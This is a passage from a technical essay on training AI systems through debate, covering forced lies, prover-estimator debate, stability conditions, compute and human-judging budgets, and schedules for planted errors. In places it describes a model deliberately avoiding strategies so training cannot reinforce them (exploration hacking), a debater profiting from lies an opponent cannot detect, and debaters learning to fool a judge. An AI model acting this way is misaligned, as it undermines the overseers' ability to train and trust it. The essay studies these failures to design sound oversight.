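With four sub-claims per claim and three levels, Bob's hit rate is 1/64. In the running example, challenging a lie then earns him about 0.111 and silence earns him 0.1, so forced practice would eventually teach him to challenge every such lie. But lying would still earn Alice 0.889, compared with 0.8 for honesty, because Bob's hit rate is far below the 1/7 needed to deter her.

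Most flaws are probably easier to find than the factors of a large number. A trainer can check whether Bob can find a given kind of flaw by planting labelled errors of that kind and measuring how often he chooses the right sub-claim. If he still does no better than chance after long practice, more visits to those positions are unlikely to help.

### Strategies that a model avoids trying

Bob may also have a winning objection available and never try it. This can happen by chance, but a capable model might deliberately avoid a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking.

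In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained AI researcher inside an AI company. One requirement is that training has come close to an equilibrium of the whole game. To support that claim, they ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing substantial rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They don't yet know how to provide such evidence and call this a major gap.

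Forced challenges solve only part of the problem, because a trainer can make Bob object but can't make him use his best objection. Buhl and colleagues list, among other early ideas, holding Alice fixed, training Bob further and checking whether her reward falls. They would count a stable reward as evidence against exploration hacking. But if Alice is already honest, her reward would stay the same whether or not Bob could expose a lie, so the trainer would also have to run the test on an Alice who lies.

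### Doubt instead of detection

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw (Brown-Cohen and Irving, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, June 2025). Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice chooses which one to examine in more detail. She gains from this choice only if she can tell that Bob's estimate is wrong, and in which direction.

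The trainer first sets the depth d and a number ρ that limits how fragile an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns ρ^−(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's current estimate p is too low (s = 1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1). She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
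3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether the claim would hold (m = 1) or fail (m = 0). With k levels left, Alice earns ρ^−k s(m − p).
4. Alice picks a sub-claim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until no levels are left.
5. Alice says once more whether p is too low, about right or too high, and the judge decides whether the final claim is true. She earns s(m − p), where m is now the judge's verdict.

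Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Step 3 checks his estimates against each other. On average, m equals the probability that his new estimates imply for the claim, so Alice profits only if those estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted.

In the factoring example, with four ranges per claim and three levels, Bob first gives the claim "x is prime" a probability of 0, so Alice misses the opening reward. He then says that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Each sub-claim therefore gets a probability of 3/4, which is consistent with his 0 for the whole claim. His estimates rise to 15/16 at the second level and 63/64 at the third.

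At the leaf, Alice can say that 63/64 is too low. She is right 63 times out of 64 and earns 1/64 each time, but in the remaining case she loses 63/64. Her average gain is

(63/64)(1/64) − (1/64)(63/64) = 0.

Saying that the estimate is too high also earns Alice nothing on average. The lie that Bob could not expose now earns her 0. If ρ is 2, an honest answer that Bob agrees with earns her 1/16, provided she can support it with an argument that meets the limit.

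### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob could also use doubt against a true claim. Suppose the claim requires all four of its sub-claims, and Bob wants to lower its probability from 1 to 0.2. He can spread the doubt across the sub-claims, lowering each one's probability only to 0.8, an error that is hard to detect. If the claim needs only three of the four, it fails only when at least two sub-claims fail together, so his estimates for the sub-claims must be wrong by 0.4 on average.

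The stability condition limits how far he can dilute his errors. Start from the correct answers to the sub-claims and suppose that errors alter them at random, in any pattern, with each answer wrong at most a fraction ε of the time. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

The smallest such ρ is the sensitivity that Li and colleagues limit in their protocol for random draws. It is 4 for the claim that needs all four sub-claims and 2 for the claim that needs three.

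The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which makes up for the dilution. If ρ is 2, an error of 0.8 that shrinks to 0.4 at the next level still counts as much. Eventually Bob either contradicts himself or reaches the judge. If his opening estimate is wrong by e, he gains ρ^−(d+1)e at the start but on average loses at least ρ^−d e afterwards.

The original theorem contained a mistake in this condition, which the July 2026 version corrects. The old definition limited each sub-claim's conditional probability of being wrong, given what happened to the others. The new one limits its overall probability of being wrong. If a claim needs three of its four sub-claims, a 10 percent limit on the conditional probabilities keeps the chance of overturning it to about 5 percent. The same limit on the overall probabilities lets the claim fail 20 percent of the time if errors always come in pairs.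 A dishonest Bob can arrange his doubts in pairs, so the proof has to cover that case.

### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, guarantees that if an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable, she has a strategy that earns at least ρ^−(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.

Soundness protects against a dishonest Alice. For each strategy she might use, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most

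P(Alice is correct) × ρ^−(d+1) + η.

The trainer can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller margin requires more computation from Bob. He may use Alice's model in his calculations, so if she knows where a flaw is, he can use that knowledge too. His computation grows exponentially with q, which limits the method to a few sub-claims at a time.

Soundness holds even for unstable arguments, because Alice does badly when she uses them. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. Mathematical steps often depend on every detail, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support them with proofs that a program can check, and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

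Together, the two parts imply that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where she commits first and Bob responds. The conditions are strict. For 95 percent accuracy with ρ = 2 and three levels, Alice may lack a stable argument on at most one question in 1,600, and the same limit applies to questions with sub-claims she can't answer.

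The theorem also doesn't show how to train Bob, only that a good enough Bob of limited size exists. Its proof fixes Alice's strategy, starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely, and corrects his estimates whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so nobody can run this procedure. Bob's estimates also only need to be good on the sub-claims that this particular Alice reaches.

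### Several updates of Bob for each update of Alice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update of Alice. Alice then learns from debates against a Bob who has had time to adapt and is close to a best response to her.

The earlier equations for the running example show the effect of this. In the second column of the table, Alice initially lies in 10 percent of debates and Bob challenges half of her lies. The last column covers a later outbreak of lying, which begins at a time when Bob challenges only 1 percent of her lies.

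| Bob's updates per update of Alice | Bob's challenge rate when lies die out | Peak share of debates with a lie in a later outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 23% |
| 5 | 75% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1.3% |

Faster learning gives Bob a better reply before Alice's lies disappear and lets him recover sooner if they return. It doesn't preserve his reply in between, because with n updates for each of Alice's, he both learns and forgets n times as fast. Under the earlier assumption about what carries over from honest answers, he still gets worse whenever Alice lies in fewer than about 1.4 percent of debates.

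A Bob who is close to a best response can still ignore every lie. If Alice lies in 1 percent of debates, he earns only 0.007 less than the best possible Bob. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob would adapt as soon as Alice switched to lying, but a trained Bob can adapt only after learning from some of her lies.

Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness. An honest Alice can teach Bob to give a high probability to whatever she claims. If she then lies and knows where the flaw is, she collects the opening reward, leads the debate to a false leaf and says that Bob's estimate is too high. If he still gives the leaf a probability of 1, she earns another 1. With ρ = 2 and three levels, this lie earns 17 times as much as an honest answer. Bob would lose so much that he might learn quickly, but Alice would profit from lying until he did.

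Kenton and colleagues didn't use this schedule in their experiment. One model played both parts, so an extra update for Bob would have changed Alice too. For stability, they set the learning rate to a quarter of the rate they used to train Alice alone. A trainer following the advice would need at least partly separate models for Alice and Bob, and could use some of Bob's extra updates to train him on stored lies.

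### What each approach needs

Trembles, a best-responding Bob and a dominant strategy for Alice ask for different things from the debaters and the trainer.

| Approach | What Bob has to do | What the trainer has to provide | Which honest arguments can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced lies and challenges | Find the flaw | Realistic lies for as long as training lasts | Fragile ones too, if Bob can find flaws in false ones |
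| Prover-estimator debate | Give estimates that Alice can't show to be wrong | Enough updates to keep Bob close to a best response | Stable ones |
| Random draws weighted by sensitivity | Follow a fixed calculation | Enough repeated debates to expose a lie | Stable ones |

For stable arguments, the protocol with random draws gives the most dependable threat, because a program can carry out Bob's part. Its guarantee also covers each question separately, while prover-estimator debate guarantees accuracy only on average. Li and colleagues expect training for dominant strategies to be much more stable in practice than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they don't test this.

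When an argument depends on every step, Bob still has to be able to find flaws, so the trainer needs to give him lies to practise on. If the flaws in such arguments are also impossible to find, none of the three approaches can separate true conclusions from false ones.

### Learning the game as well as playing it

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that theorists have largely ignored how debaters would learn to give correct answers. Earlier work showed how a judge could check an AI's answers, but training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists.

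In their model, Alice answers a series of T yes-or-no questions, and after each debate the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know how he decides, only that he belongs to a certain class of judges. They never see the correct answers. The measure of success is the number of questions Alice gets wrong.

One result is that a reward based on how many debates Bob might lose in the worst case would be the same for a capable Bob and a useless one. That number is T for every strategy, because Alice might always be right and argue perfectly. Similarly, Bob's payoff in the running example is 0.2 whether or not he would challenge a lie.

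Lechner and colleagues propose measuring his regret instead, which leaves out the debates he could not have won. Let U be the number of those debates. Alice is correct in all of them, so she makes at most T − U mistakes. Exactly one debater loses each debate, so T is the sum of their losses, and

Alice's mistakes ≤ Alice's losses + (Bob's losses − U).

The term in brackets is Bob's regret. If both debaters keep their regret low, Alice must usually be right.

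A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Alice answers the same question repeatedly and can support her answer with either of two arguments. If she uses the sound one, the judge rules for the correct answer. If she uses the unsound one, he rules for whichever answer Bob names. Alice starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only when she loses. Bob can always name the answer she gave or always name the opposite one, and the two strategies are equally good when measured by worst-case losses. With the first, there is a one in four chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, and she then keeps winning with them forever. With the second, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

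A trainer usually can't calculate Bob's regret, because that requires knowing which debates he could have won. The trainer does know this for debates with a planted error whose flaw is findable, which is another reason to track Bob's success in those debates separately.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that opposed debaters can learn much less than cooperating ones. In one example, the answer to almost every question is no, and the debaters can know this. But Alice is sure to win with that answer only if she picks, from two arguments, the one the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. The right choice varies arbitrarily from question to question, so she has to guess. Opposed debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The paper also defines a number, the debate learning dimension, that equals the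 fewest mistakes cooperating debaters can guarantee if they don't randomise.

The paper concludes that training with cooperating agents deserves more attention. But its cooperating debaters already share the goal of answering correctly, which debate training is supposed to instil. A trainer who doesn't know the correct answers can't directly reward the pair for answering correctly. The cooperating learner also keeps a perfect record of which judges remain possible, so the analysis doesn't cover one that forgets.

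The results on judge errors apply even to debaters with good intentions. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face, if the judge always follows his rule. If he departs from it in k debates on average, they make at least 1.5k mistakes. More generally, for some classes of judges with debate learning dimension D, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to kD. A learner who sees the correct answers, with k of them corrupted, can eventually bring its error rate down to the rate of corruption, but a learner who sees only verdicts may never do so, because a single wrong verdict can mislead it on many later questions.

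## The price in training compute and judge labour

Forced lies and forced zoom-ins take up debates that could have trained Alice on questions she answers freely, and a person or model has to judge those debates. The amount of extra compute and judging depends heavily on how the trainer combines forced lies with forced zoom-ins.

### A budget for 500 caught lies

Suppose the trainer wants Bob to have, say, 500 examples of a challenge that ends at a false leaf. The debate tree has three levels, with four sub-claims per claim, and each false answer rests on a single false leaf. Alice is otherwise honest, Bob never challenges voluntarily, and the judge makes no mistakes. A forced zoom-in follows a random path to the bottom of the tree, so it finds the false leaf one time in 64.

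If the trainer forces lies in 5 percent of debates and, independently, forces zoom-ins in 5 percent, then 25,600 debates contain 1,280 forced lies. Of these, 64 also have a forced zoom-in, and one of those 64 zoom-ins reaches the false leaf. At that rate, 500 catches take 12.8 million debates.

Most of this effort is wasted, because 95 percent of the forced lies go unchallenged. If the trainer always pairs a forced lie with a forced zoom-in, 32,000 debates are enough. The trainer can run them as a separate batch or mix them into a run of 640,000 debates, with the rest training Alice as usual. But Bob could then infer from any forced zoom-in that the answer is false. Forcing an equal number of zoom-ins on honest answers prevents this and raises the total to 64,000.

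A trainer who planted the error can also steer the debate to it, so that all 500 of 500 debates end with the error caught. Bob then practises proving a flaw to the judge but not finding one.

Teaching the levels in reverse order is a compromise. At the success rates given earlier (25, 22 and 20 percent for the three stages), 500 catches at each stage take about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 debates. Teaching Bob to find the flaw at every level therefore takes about 6,700 debates, provided that 500 catches per level are enough.

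The figure of 32,000 debates also holds only if Bob learns nothing during training. If his chance of a correct choice at each level rises from 1/4 to 1/2 after 100 catches, and he chooses the path himself from then on, the remaining 400 catches take 3,200 debates and the total falls to 9,600.

Depth matters more than any of these refinements. Li and colleagues proved a bound of ρ^d debates per catch. The last column of the table uses this bound with sensitivity ρ = 2, which arises, for example, when a conclusion needs three of its four sub-claims.

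| Levels | Independent forcing at 5% each | Paired, every sub-claim needed | Paired, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3.2 million | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 12.8 million | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 51.2 million | 128,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 204.8 million | 512,000 | 16,000 |

With ρ = 2 and three levels, 4,000 debates are enough, but each lie takes more work to plant. Overturning a claim requires at least two of its sub-claims to be false, so the trainer has to plant at least eight false leaves instead of one.

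### Generating debates and updating the models

In a three-level debate Alice splits a claim three times, so 32,000 paired debates require 96,000 splits. If a program draws the path at random, Bob's choices require almost no compute. The trainer can also stop a debate as soon as the path leaves the planted error, since Bob can no longer win honestly. Three-quarters of debates then end after the first choice, and Alice writes about 42,000 splits. Stopping early works only for planted errors, because the trainer has to know where the flaw is.

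Kenton and colleagues provide the best measurements of the resources needed for ordinary debate training, without forced moves. They sampled the judge eight times per debate, cut the learning rate to a quarter of the rate for training Alice alone, and devoted about half of each batch to Bob's critiques. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak accuracy. If progress were proportional to both the learning rate and Alice's share of the batch, debate would take eight times as many steps, but this is a rough estimate because learning rarely scales so simply.

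Each step also involves more text. Suppose the trainer samples eight versions of whichever turn it is training. Training Alice's turn then takes eight solutions, eight critiques and 64 verdicts, while training Bob's takes one solution, eight critiques and 64 verdicts. So for every eight solutions that train Alice, the models write 25 messages and the judge gives 128 verdicts. Without Bob, there would be eight messages and 64 verdicts.

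The judge's verdicts can be the longest part of the generated text. Early in the runs without Bob, the judge wrote about 3,000 words per verdict, or 24,000 words for eight, whereas Bob's critiques were limited to at most 150 words. The debaters' hidden reasoning adds to their share. Kenton and colleagues point out that training one model to play both Alice and Bob may interfere with its learning, while using separate models would double the memory needed.

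### What forced moves do to the other debates

Forced moves can also corrupt the training signal. In the paired budget, Alice tells 32,000 lies, and the random path misses the flaw in 31,500 of them. Under the running example's payoffs, those lies earn her an average of 0.889, compared with 0.8 for honesty. If the trainer updated Alice on these debates, she would learn to lie, which the exercise is meant to deter.

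Leaving a forced lie out of the update isn't quite enough, because many training methods compare each answer with the average reward of its group, and the lie still affects that average. Suppose seven of eight answers are honest and score 0.8, and the eighth is a forced lie that goes unchallenged and scores 0.9. The average is 0.8125, so the honest answers fall slightly below it and become less likely. If Bob exposes the lie, it scores 0.2, the average drops to 0.725, and the honest answers are well above it. The trainer should therefore keep forced lies in their own groups, which also makes them easy to exclude from Alice's updates.

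Forced zoom-ins on honest answers do less damage because they raise Alice's payoff only from 0.8 to 0.9. The update should not count a forced challenge as Bob's decision, so that it doesn't discourage him from making challenges.

### Judge decisions in hours

Human judges' time is usually scarcer than training compute. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. At ten minutes per debate, a judge who works 2,000 hours a year can decide 12,000 debates a year.

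| Plan for 500 catches, three levels | Debates | Human judging at ten minutes each | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forcing | 12.8 million | 2.1 million hours | 1,067 |
| Paired, every sub-claim needed | 32,000 | 5,333 hours | 2.7 |
| Paired, ρ = 2 | 4,000 | 667 hours | 0.3 |
| Steered to the error | 500 | 83 hours | 0.04 |

The early free-text debates took much longer than the ten-minute target. Capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and still could not reliably find the right answer. Online workers were faster, but they rushed, and the researchers worried about the quality of their decisions. At an hour each, the 32,000 paired debates would take 16 working years to judge. If recursion reduces each dispute to a question that takes a minute, they would take 533 hours. Judge labour therefore depends as much on how narrow the final claim is as on the number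 of debates.

Planted errors can save most of this labour. The trainer knows which 31,500 of the 32,000 paths miss the flaw, so a program can score those debates and send only the other 500 to the judge. But a judge who saw only false leaves would soon learn to reject everything. Adding 500 true leaves brings the total to 1,000 decisions, or 167 hours.

This reduces judge labour only when training Bob to find flaws. When Alice answers freely, the trainer doesn't know the correct verdict, so the judge still has to supply it.

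### Cheaper judges and the errors they share

A model can judge far more cheaply than a person. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives costs of $0.37 to $4.11 per 1,000 items for three language models that graded text against a list of criteria. At those prices, eight verdicts on each of the 32,000 paired debates would cost between $95 and about $1,050, and eight on each of the 12.8 million independently forced debates would cost between $38,000 and $421,000. Human judges paid $50 an hour would cost about $267,000 for a single verdict on each of the 32,000. Debates may take longer to judge than the graded texts did, but models would still be much cheaper than people at ten times these prices.

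Model judges save human labour, but their verdicts may not be good enough. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested models on scoring debate speeches. Some models agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. A constant shift like this does little harm when the trainer only compares answers within a group, but it matters when the judge has to accept or reject a claim, because more honest answers then fail. A judge can also agree with people about the quality of a speech while both are wrong about whether its claims are true.

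Sampling a judge several times reduces only random error. If its votes are independent and split evenly on average, eight votes reduce the typical error in the reward from 0.5 to about 0.18. If the judge always misjudges a certain kind of lie, all eight votes are wrong. Adding a different model may not help. The specialised decision models in the rubric study cost only about a cent per 1,000 items, but they were "wrong in the same places", as the study's subtitle puts it.

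Training also leads debaters to exploit these errors. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice alone on a fifth of their problems, her reward on those problems rose faster, but her accuracy on new ones was worse. They concluded that fooling a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics problems, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question while each problem needs its own mathematics. Reusing a small stock of planted lies to save money is therefore risky. Bob might learn a few phrases that win over the judge whether Alice's answer is a lie or honest.

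A sensible approach is to have a model judge most debates and people check a random sample. Checking 1 percent of 32,000 debates takes about 53 hours at ten minutes each. If the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the sample gives its error rate to within about 3.3 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. The trainer should repeat the check during training, because a judge that was reliable at the start may not stay so. Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit before using debate, to test whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says.

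### Writing out the whole argument

Another way to save human labour is to make the debaters do more of the work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does very little work and an honest debater does little more than it would take to solve the problem.

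The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those steps and decides whether the disputed one is correct.

If the argument has T steps, each debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, but the judge needs at most one human judgement. The debaters predict what people would say about each step, and only the judge's question goes to an actual person. Bob can always find a false step by working through the argument himself, so Alice can't hide a flaw that neither of them can find.

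People don't always agree, so a second version treats each human judgement as a probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

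This number of judgements is constant in theory but can be enormous. It depends on K, which measures how much the final answer can change when the individual judgements change slightly. The published protocol asks for

192(150K)² ln 100

judgements of the disputed step, which is about 20 million even when K = 1. At ten minutes each, that would take 3.3 million hours. These constants come from a proof that made no attempt to keep them small, and a version checked in the proof language Lean uses different ones. The important point is that the number stays the same whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million, though it quadruples whenever K doubles.

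The debaters' workload is even larger. For an argument of 10,000 steps with K = 1, an honest debater draws about 60 million predictions of human judgement at every step, or about 600 billion in total. A trained model could estimate each probability directly, but it would still have to produce and check all the steps.

Recursive debate avoids most of this writing. With four sub-claims per claim and three levels, Alice states 12 sub-claims in a single debate, compared with 84 in the full tree. With ten sub-claims and four levels, she states 40 of 11,110. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the need to write everything out "a significant sacrifice". Writing everything out for a large change to a program would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

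Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarcer. Writing 84 sub-claims instead of 12 is a small burden if a model writes them and a person's time is expensive. Writing 11,110 may be a large one, and some arguments are too long to write out at all. The protocol also still needs forced lies, though a trainer can easily plant an error in a complete written argument and score Bob's answer without a judge.

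The theory doesn't protect against a judge who is systematically wrong, and a protocol that depends on one judgement has no others to correct it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if human judgement failed on a limited set of questions.

### Choosing ε over training

The budget so far has used a constant rate ε of forced lies. A trainer can instead vary ε during the run or between kinds of lie.

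A fixed rate is the simplest choice and protects Bob against forgetting for as long as training lasts. In card games, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, gave every move the same small minimum probability and got much stronger play in rarely reached positions, with no loss in overall speed of convergence. But their method works through the whole game tree, so it examines rare positions however small the minimum is. A debate trainer has to sample debates instead, and halving ε doubles the number of debates per lie.

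The fixed rate also changes the game. Bernasconi and colleagues note that a method which only approximates the equilibrium of a game with fixed trembles can't reduce both the distance from Nash equilibrium and the average regret across all decision points to zero. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, similarly notes that a fixed entropy bonus leads models to the equilibrium of a different game.

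Garrido-Merchán interprets trembling-hand perfection as a schedule in which exploration shrinks to zero. In one of his examples, each player should choose the first move 40 percent of the time. With a lot of randomness, both choose it half the time. As the randomness shrinks, their rates move to 41.8 and 38.7 percent, then to 40.4 and 39.6, and approach 40. The learner can follow this path step by step instead of finding the final solution directly.

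Bernasconi and colleagues lowered the trembles gradually in their experiments, multiplying the minimum probability by 0.9999 after each training phase. They set the weight on the entropy term to the square of that probability so that it shrank faster.

In debate training, a decreasing schedule of forced lies gives Bob most of his practice at the start, when he needs it. For example, the trainer could force lies in 20 percent of the first 10,000 debates and halve the rate after every 10,000.

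| Schedule over 40,000 debates | Forced lies in total | Forced lies in the last 10,000 debates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5% | 1,000 | 250 |
| Falling from 20% to 2.5% | 3,750 | 250 |
| Fixed at 20% | 8,000 | 2,000 |

During training, the rate of forced lies should stay above the thresholds found earlier, which are about 1.4 percent if Bob recognises lies and at least 12.5 percent if he can't. A cruder way to meet the theory's requirement that trembles vanish is to keep the forced lies until training ends and remove them when Alice is deployed.

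The trainer should lower ε only while Bob's success on a separate set of planted lies does not fall. His average reward is a misleading measure because it depends on how common lies are. Even if he challenges every lie and no honest answers, it falls from 0.32 when 20 percent of answers are lies to 0.206 when 1 percent are. Garrido-Merchán describes a similarly misleading drop in a single-player example, where reducing the randomness lowers the reported value from 1.68 to 1.00 only because the entropy bonus disappears.

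Tests on planted lies also show which kinds of lie to force more often in training. Suppose there are ten kinds, and Bob exposes 90 percent of the lies in nine of them but only 10 percent in the tenth. If the trainer forces each kind in proportion to how often Bob misses it, the tenth kind makes up half of all forced lies instead of 10 percent, and Bob gets five times as much practice on it in the same number of debates.

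If Bob never exposes a certain kind of lie, adding more lies of that kind gives him no successes to learn from, so the trainer should first steer him close to the flaw. The other kinds also need a guaranteed share of the lies, or Bob may start missing them.

Testing Bob on planted lies also takes judging time. If he exposes 30 of 100 planted lies of one kind, his estimated success rate is 30 percent, give or take about 9 points, which is safely above the one in seven needed to deter Alice in the running example. Testing ten kinds of lies this way requires 1,000 verdicts, or another 167 hours of human judging each time the trainer runs the test.
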